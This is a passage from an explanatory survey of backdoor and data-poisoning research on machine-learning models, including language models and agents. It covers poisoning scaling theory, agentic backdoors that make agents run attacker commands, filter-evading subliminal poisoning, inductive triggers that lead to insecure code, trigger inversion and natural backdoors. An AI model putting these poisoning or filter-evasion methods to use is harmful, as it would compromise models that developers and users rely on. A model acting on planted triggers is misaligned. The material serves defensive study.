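Seddik and Seddik offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They analyse a single artificial neuron, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two Gaussian clouds of points, each densest at its centre and thinning out in a bell curve in every direction. The cloud centred at $\mu$ is labelled positive, and the one centred at $-\mu$ is labelled negative. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the positive points, moves them a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction $v$, and relabels them negative. This shift is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Because $\pi$ is a share of one class, the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset is $\pi/2$, but the factor of two does not affect how the quantities scale.

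The neuron gives each input $x$ a score,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

and predicts the positive class if the score is above zero. The first term is an ordinary linear rule. The second measures how far the input lies along a direction $u$, squares that distance and multiplies it by $\beta/2$. The direction $u$ is the neuron's feature, in the sense of a property of the input that it can detect. Training chooses the values that minimise the squared difference between the scores and the labels, which are +1 and −1. The main results are for a trigger that an unpoisoned neuron would not react to, because it points in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes.

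Suppose the features are frozen, so $u$ is a random direction that training cannot change. In high dimensions, $u$ is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the squared term cannot detect the trigger and only the linear term can. The poisoned points tilt $w$ against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, because their pull grows with their number and their distance from the clean points. When the attacker later uses the trigger, it moves the input a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger direction, which lowers the score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$.

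Now suppose the features are learned, so training can also turn $u$ towards the trigger. The squared distance along $u$ is then about $\alpha^2$ for a triggered input and small for most clean ones, so it detects the trigger well. Training gives $\beta$ a negative value proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The squared term then lowers the score of a triggered input by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^2 \times \alpha^2 = \pi\alpha^4$.

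An attacker with fewer poisoned examples can compensate with a stronger trigger, as long as $\pi\alpha^2$ stays the same with frozen features, or $\pi\alpha^4$ with learned features. If $\pi$ falls by a factor of 100, $\alpha$ has to rise by a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ with frozen features, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ with learned features.

| | Frozen features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
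| What training changes | Tilt of $w$, proportional to $\pi\alpha$ | Size of $\beta$, proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ |
| Effect of the trigger on the score | Proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$ | Proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$ |
| Trigger strength needed with 22 times less poison | 4.7 times greater | 2.2 times greater |
| Trigger strength needed with 100 times less poison | 10 times greater | 3.2 times greater |

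These proportions hold when there is little poison. As the products grow, the attack success rate levels off at the same ceiling in both cases, just below 100%. If an unpoisoned neuron is right 93% of the time, for example, the ceiling is about 98.5%. Feature learning therefore lets the backdoor work with fewer poisoned examples but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case, because any loss is proportional to $\pi^2$ or smaller.

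The proof for learned features assumes that $u$ points as directly at the trigger as the data allow. When Seddik and Seddik instead let gradient descent choose $u$, with $\pi$ at 10%, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. Partial overlap is usually enough, because the squared term becomes the attacker's easier route once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 32% when $\pi$ is 1% and 10% when $\pi$ is 0.01%.

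Tests of the scaling laws used pairs of classes from three standard image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, the neuron was trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from Gaussian clouds that matched the average image of each class and how the pixels vary together. The required trigger strength closely followed the predicted powers of $\pi$, about $-1/4$ with learned features and $-1/2$ without. On the MNIST pair, with $\pi$ at 1% and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 97% with learned features and 15% without.

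The points came from Gaussian clouds, as the theory assumes, so this result confirms the calculations more than it shows how real images behave. The two MNIST models also differed in clean accuracy, which was 97% for the one that learned features and 85% for the other. A further comparison replaced the single neuron with a neural network. A weaker trigger was also enough when this network could learn features, at every poison fraction tested.

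### Does feature learning explain the constant number?

Seddik and Seddik call their result the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues. Their result explains why rare poison can be more dangerous than a linear model predicts, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the dataset grows. If the attacker uses the same trigger on datasets of different sizes, the trigger strength $\alpha$ is fixed, so keeping either $\pi\alpha^2$ or $\pi\alpha^4$ constant means keeping the poisoned fraction $\pi$ constant. The number of poisoned examples then has to grow in proportion to the dataset. Feature learning changes how much stronger the trigger must be to make up for a smaller $\pi$, but the attacker still has to strengthen it.

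In the pretraining experiments the poison fraction fell about 22-fold, so the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times stronger, but the researchers used the same string throughout. A larger model might react more strongly to the same string, as if $\alpha$ had increased, and a factor of 2.2 is small enough to make this plausible. But model size cannot explain the result for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, because the model and the trigger were the same at every dataset size. There the poison fraction fell about 100-fold, which should have required a trigger 3.2 times stronger, yet about the same number of examples was enough.

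A different part of the theory probably explains the constant number better. In both versions, the required trigger strength is proportional to how widely the clean data spread in the trigger's direction. This follows from the paper's formulas and agrees with Flynn and colleagues, although the paper's commentary states the reverse. Gaussian clouds have some spread in every direction, so every additional clean point helps fix how the neuron responds along the trigger. Clean text has almost no spread in the direction of a string that practically never occurs in it. As the spread shrinks to zero, so does the required strength, and even a tiny fraction of poisoned examples is enough.

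Manoj and Blum's theorem likewise concerns triggers that never appear in clean data. If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant only when the trigger is absent from clean data. If the trigger also appears in clean text, followed by normal behaviour, an attacker should need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

### Backdoors that make an agent act

Backdoors that cause more harmful behaviour may need far more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then gave each model clean training in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful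 commands. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command the attacker had chosen. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained that command.

With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 1.4% after the last stage. With 50,000 documents, it was 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium model and 0.8% for the large model. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the jump at the medium size suggests chance had a large effect. The larger models also had larger training sets in these runs, so it is unclear from these results whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data mattered more.

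This is consistent with the result for gibberish, because the agent had to produce one specific command, in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned documents, after three further stages of training. But 250 is not a general estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs.

The main experiments poisoned much more of the data, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 500,000 poisoned documents judging by the smaller doses. The researchers compared a rare string with an ordinary trigger, a type of file path that can appear in a user's own request. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document tested.

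| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, after pretraining | Ordinary trigger, after fine-tuning | Ordinary trigger, after the last stage | Rare string, after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning made the attack more successful, apparently because the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. The two later stages changed little. In single attempts, rather than the best of 32, the largest model ran the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one percentage point of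 the clean ones on general tests.

All three models in the table were trained on the same amounts of text and poison, so the differences between the rows come from model size and chance. Chance had a large effect, as the medium model's result with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over its three runs. Even so, the average rose with size for both triggers. Size made little difference when the poison taught models to produce gibberish, since 250 documents were enough for even the smallest model that Souly and colleagues tested. For the harder behaviour, Hu and colleagues found that a larger model learned much more from the same poison.

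## Why a planted trigger resembles an ordinary feature of the data

If a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor, the obvious defence is to find and remove them before training. Statisticians face a similar problem when an adversary adds a small share of false points to a dataset, and they have methods that look for outliers. These methods depend on knowing something about the honest data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and argues that without one, no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

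### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues added computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the correct label "cat" in place. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to answer "cat" when the researchers added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger. But a dataset could plausibly contain many cats in hats by accident, for example because a photographer enjoyed dressing up cats.

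The second example needed no tampering. A model trained on the ordinary ImageNet pictures tends to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture of another object. An earlier group had found that deer antlers work the same way on models trained on CIFAR-10. The tennis ball is the weaker example because the altered picture does show a tennis ball, whereas a horse with antlers is still not a deer and a dog in a hat is still not a cat.

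A filter that keeps the cats in hats leaves the backdoor in place, but one that removes them must also remove any other group of examples that share an unusual property and a label, including many useful examples. The pictures could be identical whether an attacker or a photographer added the hats, so analysing them cannot reveal who did.

### What a perfect knowledge of clean data would change

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a general version of this claim. Their detector receives a training set of $N$ examples and must decide whether an attacker has replaced some of them. It knows the exact distribution of clean data but not the attacker's distribution. It has to work for every possible pair of distributions that overlap by at most $\beta$, where $\beta = 0$ means that no poisoned example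 could ever occur in clean data. To keep its probability of error at or below $\alpha$, the detector needs at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

training examples, where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of different examples that could exist. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, an overlap of 1% and an error rate of one in four, that is more than $10^{900}$ examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, the detector can do no better than a coin flip.

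A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over a huge set of possibilities, and the attacker draws poison only from a secret selection of 1% of them. Each poisoned image is ordinary, so a detector can notice the selection only when images start to repeat. But this attack would hardly plant a useful backdoor, so the theorem's standard for detection is stricter than most defenders need. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific settings.

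The exception at $\beta = 0$ matters more in practice. If poisoned examples never occur in clean data, a detector that knows the clean distribution can recognise them. The backdoors in Manoj and Blum's theorem are of this type. In principle, a defender could spot a sticker that appears in no clean photograph, but a hat would remain ambiguous. Spotting the sticker is still difficult because no defender knows everything that clean photographs can contain.

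### Four assumptions behind existing filters

Every filter has to fill this gap with an assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions of earlier defences into four groups. The most common assumption is that poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network. The defender trains a model, records the numbers its later layers compute for each example, and looks for a separate cluster. An attacker who expects this can design poisoned examples that mix with the clean ones, as another group showed in 2022.

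The evidence on separation in language models is mixed. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found five internal features in Qwen3-8B that changed strongly in at least two of three different backdoors. Suppressing one of these features completely stopped a fourth backdoor that the team had not used to find them. This backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. The effect was weaker on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly. Finding the features also required a backdoored model, a clean copy and the trigger.

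Two other studies looked at Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) concludes that the backdoor works through the model's normal mechanisms for handling languages, so a search for unusual activity could miss it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that the signal from a Latin phrase, which switches the output from English to French, travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. A defence that looks for language-like activity would miss this signal. Where a defender should look seems to depend on details of the backdoor that the defender doesn't know.

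Other filters assume something about the trigger's shape, for example that it is small. A hat violates this assumption but still looks natural. Attackers have even more freedom with text, and *GradSentry* (2026) lists attacks whose trigger is a grammatical structure or a writing style spread over whole sentences.

A filter can also ignore the trigger and look at accuracy, assuming that training on poisoned examples does not help a model with clean ones. This works well against false labels, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" teaches the model nothing useful about signs. But poisoned examples with correct labels can pass the filter, because a cat in a hat labelled "cat" still helps the model recognise cats.

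The remaining assumption is that, in the clean data, features that occur in more examples than the attacker controls are enough for good accuracy. If so, the learner can safely ignore everything rarer. Partition-and-vote training, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data, relies on this assumption to give a guarantee against poisoning. But Feldman's work on rare cases suggests that the assumption does not hold for real datasets, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that such guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples if the model is to stay accurate.

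### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, tied to what makes a backdoor work. They treat a feature $\phi$ as a yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with this feature when exactly $k$ other examples with it were in the training set. The output here is the margin, the score of the labelled class minus the highest score of any other class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

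$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more training picture of it helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little.

The researchers assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. Before poisoning, the model does not give the attacker's label to triggered inputs, so $g_\phi(0)$ is low. A successful attack makes $g_\phi$ high, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. The researchers argue that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

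The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how each training example affects the network's output on every other. The researchers train many networks on random subsets of the data. For each example $z$, they then fit one weight per training example, so that the sum of the weights in a subset predicts the output on $z$ after training on that subset. Poisoned examples strongly raise each other's outputs, so the defender searches for the group of $p$ examples whose members do this most, compared with the effect of examples outside the group.

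The guarantee is that this group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if

$$\delta > 2pC\,\varepsilon^{1/2} n^{1/4},$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger's lead in strength over any other feature, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the fitted predictions, $n$ is the size of the training set and $C$ is a constant. Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible in general, and the defender does not know $p$. The team therefore ran a rough search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes, scored examples by how often they turned up, and usually removed the top 10%. The guarantee does not cover this shortcut.

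The experiments tested eight combinations of attack and poison fraction on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rate for four of them after three defences. Activation clustering relies on separation inside the network, and self-paced learning relies on the effect on accuracy.

| Attack | Poison fraction | No defence | Activation clustering | Self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
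| False labels, single location | 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| False labels, three locations | 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

Across all eight settings, the new method cut the attack success rate to 3.6% or less and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Self-paced learning did about as well in six settings and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The new method was clearly better only when the poisoned images had correct labels and no distortion, where the assumption about accuracy is weakest.

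The new assumption failed at first in one setting, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data. Even a random half of the training set contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimate ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, but this rose to 99.3% when the team used random 30% subsets. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, whereas a defender would have to guess the right subset size.

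The triggers in these tests were small artificial patterns, so it is unclear how the method would handle the hats. The method also required training 100,000 models for each setting. This took about a day on 16 graphics processors because each network was small and trained in 40 seconds. Doing the same with a large language model would be too expensive for anyone.

### Filters for language-model data

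Text filters catch crude attacks well. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two on a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to judge the examples. Both removed every poisoned example.

The team then built an attack that leaves no such word. They told one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They removed every answer that hinted at the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model as judge. The remaining replies were short and harmless, such as the definition of an API as "a software intermediary". Other models trained on these replies still tended to name the target as their favourite.

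The filters flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers gave them the target and an explanation of the attack. They flagged a similar share of clean examples, so they did little better than guessing. After the judge with all this information had filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of its answers, compared with 80% after random removal of a tenth of the data. Rewriting every reply with another model lowered the rate only to 60%.

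That experiment planted a hidden preference without a trigger. In the backdoor version, the team also reworded the prompts to show faint sympathy for Reagan and took the replies from a model told to admire Catholicism. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and the same strong filters did not prevent this. But the attack needs a large share of the data to be poisoned. Half of the examples in the backdoor dataset were, and Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the fraction poisoned, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The attack therefore mainly threatens developers who take a whole dataset from one supplier.

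Filters can also miss smaller amounts of poisoned data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 harmless ones and set several anomaly detectors to flag the most unusual 2%. Most configurations flagged none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training text on the right subject.

Training a test model on a suspicious batch can also miss a backdoor, because adding clean data can strengthen it. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else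 in English.

Researchers call this transfer of traits through unrelated data subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for dolphins spread about equally well through text on unrelated subjects and text that contradicted it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that tracing behaviour back to individual training examples, as Khaddaj and colleagues do, does not reliably filter out such data either. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer in tests with animal preferences, without harming task performance.

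### Triggers that are missing from the training data

All these filters need the trigger to be in the training data. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) showed that a backdoor can work without this. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns the trigger by generalising from other examples. One model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out and the character was a killer, it adopted murderous goals. Neither that year nor those goals had appeared in its training data.

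A trigger can also be a concept. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) trained models to write insecure code when they were working alongside other AI agents, but left out of training five types of clue that other agents were present. A model trained on a broad range of other clues still inserted flaws in response to the omitted ones, 97.6% of the time by one automated check and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so only 18.5% of the time. The broad training set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

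Such a trigger can arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The training data contained no fishing trips, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 8.7% of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none from a user bored on a road trip.

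Models do not always generalise in this way. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), one planted trigger worked only in close variants of its original wording. But when a model does generalise this way, searching the data for the trigger is useless, and a filter has to recognise the examples from which the model will infer it. This is possible if the defender already knows the inference. Draganov and colleagues gave their filters full details of two attacks by Betley's group. The language-model judge removed all the poisoned examples from both, while counting words caught all of them in a set of facts about Hitler but none in a set about Israeli dishes. A defender who has not thought of the inference cannot give a filter these details.

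### Stating which features ought to matter

The argument about hats concerns where a feature came from, which a defender may not need to know. A rule that a hat must never change the model's label from dog to cat removes the ambiguity. A model that satisfies the rule is safe from this trigger, whether an attacker or a photographer supplied it.

Manoj and Blum put this reply into mathematical form. Their learner receives a list $\mathcal{F}$ of changes that never alter the correct label, such as all sufficiently small changes to an image. It then looks for a classifier $h$ with a low robust loss on the training set $S$:

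$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{F}}(h, S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \max_{\mathrm{patch}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}\big[h(\mathrm{patch}(x)) \neq y\big]$$

An example counts as an error if any change on the list makes the classifier disagree with the label. If the list includes adding the sticker, no classifier can both label clean stop signs "stop" with or without it and label the poisoned ones "speed limit". Given enough data and a model class that is not too flexible, the learner therefore either obtains a classifier that resists the backdoor or finds that the loss stays high and rejects the dataset. When Manoj and Blum tried this on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the fraction of poisoned examples.

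The same list underlies their result that filtering out poison is about as hard as learning a classifier robust to backdoors, so a training method that tolerates poison does not avoid the problem of finding it. If at most a third of the data is poisoned, an algorithm that removes enough poison and keeps nearly all clean examples also yields a robust classifier, because the learner can minimise the robust loss on what is left. Conversely, a robust classifier can filter out poison because its predictions differ from the labels of poisoned examples, but this requires a poison fraction of at most one sixth and a training method that tolerates twice the actual fraction.

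The equivalence concerns how much data the tasks require. It extends to computing time only when the learner can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with linear classifiers and simple sets of changes. For other models, this minimisation may be intractable. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's trigger is on the learner's list of changes, so a list of small changes gives no protection against a trigger such as a hat.

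Such a list is easier to write for road signs than for language. A user's name, the date and the language of a request should all affect some answers, so a model that always ignored them would be worse. It is easier to name behaviours that no input should cause, such as secretly inserting a security flaw into a program. By that standard, the insecure code in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* is unacceptable however the model came to write it, but a defender checking for such behaviour still has to find an input that triggers it.

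## Triggers in models that nobody tampered with

Anyone who has a model's weights can search for an input pattern that makes the model switch to a chosen behaviour. Researchers developed this technique, called trigger inversion, to recover planted triggers, but it also finds triggers in models trained normally on clean data. Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data cannot prevent these natural backdoors, because the data contains none. Natural backdoors seem to be common in ordinary image classifiers.

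### How the search works

Unlike training, trigger inversion keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the trigger instead. For a patch on an image, the trigger consists of a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, and it turns an image $x$ into

$$g(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. The search in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* looks for the trigger that minimises

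$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(g(x)),\,y_t\big) + \lambda k\,(\Phi/\beta)^b\Big].$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives triggered images the target label $y_t$. In the second term, $\Phi$ measures how much the trigger changes the image (for a patch, the number of altered pixels), $\beta$ is the largest change allowed, and $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. Because $b$ is greater than 1, the penalty rises steeply near the limit. A few hundred clean images are usually enough to search for a trigger, which the researchers then test on many more.

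The researchers count a trigger as a backdoor if the model is otherwise accurate, the same transformation changes the model's classification of most of the inputs it targets, and people would still put the altered input in its original class. No formula captures human judgement, so in practice they replace the last condition with a limit $\beta$ on the trigger's size, set to the size of comparable planted triggers.

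### Fifty-six downloaded models

The study, published in 2022, examined 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse programs, all downloaded from the internet. In one standard image network, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, produced the same wrong answer on 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of about 90% of test reviews.

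The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65. Much of this gap arises because the older scanners found only patches, while the new search also covered changes to the whole image, such as colour filters. The table shows results for some of these trigger types on 20 classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. The researchers tried five or six target classes per model, and each figure is the average of the models' best results.

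| Natural trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Pattern blended faintly into the image | 86.4% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise lighting | 89.8% |
| Half of the image replaced with a picture of another class | 99.95% |
| Slight warping of the image | 31.5% |

Replacing half of a picture of a car with half an aeroplane changes the class a person would give it, so these triggers meet the numerical limit but not the definition behind it. One text trigger has a similar problem. It made the model classify negative reviews as positive by adding the words "compelling refreshing refreshing", which are reasonable evidence of a positive review. The total of 315 therefore overstates the number of triggers that resemble a planted backdoor. The small patch and "tomatoes" are harder to dismiss, because neither gives a person a reason to change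 their answer.

### Natural backdoors and universal perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small change, computed for a particular model, that can make the model misclassify most inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes the patch version as a "ghost" backdoor because its effect on a clean model is similar to that of a trigger on a backdoored one. The review adds that an attacker can choose a planted trigger freely, whereas the form of a universal patch depends on the model.

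According to the 2022 study, natural backdoors are a broader category than universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is usually imperceptible and has no particular target class, while a natural backdoor can be a visible patch or filter that produces one chosen answer. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by cause. They say a universal perturbation exploits the model's sensitivity and need not resemble anything in its training data, while a natural backdoor exploits a correlation the model learned from clean data, such as a word that happens to occur mostly with one label.

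The cause of a trigger matters for prevention, but a search cannot establish it. Searches find both kinds of trigger in the same way, by optimising an input against a finished model. Showing that a trigger comes from the training data takes further evidence, for example that the trigger also works on other models trained on the same data.

The 2022 study provides some evidence of this kind. Triggers computed for three image classifiers also worked on classifiers with different architectures, mostly with success rates above 70%. The models shared training data, but they also shared a task and were all convolutional networks, so the data may not be the only reason the triggers transferred. Triggers computed for one family of architectures generally worked better within that family. Retraining one network with different settings, such as another batch size or optimiser, weakened some triggers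 but left their success rates at around 50% or more.

### Variable names that mislead code models

Triggers are easier to trace to the data when they are words, because researchers can count how often each word occurs with each label. Chen and colleagues did this for models that process code. Their triggers were names of variables and functions, which a programmer can change without affecting what the program does. They tested 44 scenarios, combining five models with four tasks: detecting defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it.

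They concluded that natural backdoors are common in these models, but most of the effects were weak. They report an attack success rate for 38 scenarios, and it exceeded 50% in three and was below 10% in 30. All three strong results came from defect detection, where the models chose between two answers and were right only 60% to 66% of the time. Models this unreliable may be easy to switch from one answer to the other. Planted triggers succeeded almost 100% of the time on the same task.

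Natural triggers were also harder to detect from the network's internal representations. In CodeBERT, one of the models, adding a planted trigger moved the last layer's representation of the code by an average distance of 7.82, compared with 2.82 for a natural trigger. Inputs with the planted trigger formed a separate cluster, but those with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean ones, so a filter that looks for clusters would have trouble detecting the natural trigger. Part of the difference may be due to the natural trigger's weaker effect, since a trigger that changes fewer answers can be expected to move the representations less.

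To test whether the data was responsible, the team calculated how often each word in the training code occurred with the target label and flagged those more than three standard deviations above the average. Every trigger they examined in code search and summarisation contained at least one flagged word, and removing it weakened the trigger much more than removing another word. But the five most biased words worked only slightly better than random words when used alone, so the combination also matters. By contrast, changing seven training settings one at a time left the success rate of the defect-detection triggers at around 40%.

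This is good evidence that the triggers use correlations in the data, but some of these correlations are sensible. For example, the trigger name "company_sell_close_Compare_Close" made a model describe code that opens something as closing it. A programmer who saw that name would also suspect that the code closes something. Chen and colleagues do not count legitimate clues as natural backdoors, but they accept that the boundary is not always clear.

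Even a sensible clue can have a harmful effect. In a search for code that reads credentials from a file, renaming the variable "path" to "filename" moved a piece of code with a hardcoded secret key from sixth to second place. "Filename" is a natural name in such code, so a developer could cause this change by accident.

### Clean models in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, tested backdoor detectors on mixtures of clean and poisoned models. Natural backdoors mattered to the programme because a natural trigger could make a detector classify a clean model as poisoned. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes three attempts to study the problem in traditional networks.

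They began with clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors had misjudged. In nine of the twelve rounds they analysed, this was true of 121 of 1,490 clean models, or about 8%. In some rounds, the misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately perturbed inputs to teach it to resist them. In others, many came from the same dataset. But they did not confirm that any of these models contained a natural trigger, and the detectors may simply have performed poorly on unfamiliar models.

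A more direct test used networks that classify traffic signs. The researchers computed patches against clean and poisoned models, in three sizes and two positions, with five random starting points for each. Large patches often worked on both kinds of model, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it, were a fairer comparison because they matched the planted triggers in form.

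On poisoned models, some of these searches rediscovered the planted trigger. Among small patches with a success rate above 80% that started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the researchers excluded patches with the same starting class and wrong label as a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models gave similar results, and no small patch on the sign exceeded 80%. Planted triggers almost always had a 100% success rate. Small patches of random noise or pictures of unfamiliar signs rarely worked, so covering part of the sign does not alone explain the effect.

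These natural triggers were weaker than the best ones in the 2022 study. The two results need not conflict, because the traffic-sign networks had been adversarially trained to varying degrees and the 2022 figures are for the best of several target classes. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the programme's scores, although a less reliable trigger could still be dangerous in use.

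In their third study, they looked for shortcuts in satellite images. In their example, a model learns to associate football pitches with schools, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. They trained a classifier on over a million images and compared its errors within each class across times of day, months, regions and levels of cloud cover. For military facilities, its accuracy on images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from its accuracy at other times by 14.3 standard errors.

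That figure shows that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the difference was large, because a small difference can produce the same figure with enough images. The researchers also reported the most extreme result from many possible time windows. They compared different photographs instead of changing one feature of the same photograph, so the time of day may have coincided with something else that made the images easier or harder. The method found conditions in which the model performs differently, but it didn't find a trigger that someone could add to an image.

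There is even less evidence on large language models. The report has a chapter on natural Trojans in these models, but its experiments used planted triggers. The researchers poisoned one copy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, with the trigger word "thick" and another with "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the poisoned copy gave more attention to its trigger word than the clean model did. This helps explain how planted triggers work, but it does not show whether clean language models have natural ones. Chen and colleagues tested two language models with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters on code summaries, and the triggers worked only 2.6% to 10.4% of the time.

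### Is it a backdoor if nobody holds the secret?

One could object that these findings are ordinary errors or adversarial examples with a more alarming name. Nobody chose the trigger or keeps it secret, and it usually works less often than a planted one. Reese and colleagues themselves prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "Trojan" implies intent.

A trigger found in an untampered model can be as reliable as a planted one. The small patch that fooled an ImageNet model 93.8% of the time was slightly more reliable than the planted yellow square in *BadNets*. But planting a trigger does seem to make a model easier to fool. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) observed that universal perturbations can be smaller on backdoored models than on clean ones, because they exploit the shortcut that the planted trigger created. They built a detector based on this difference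 and tested it on 240 models.

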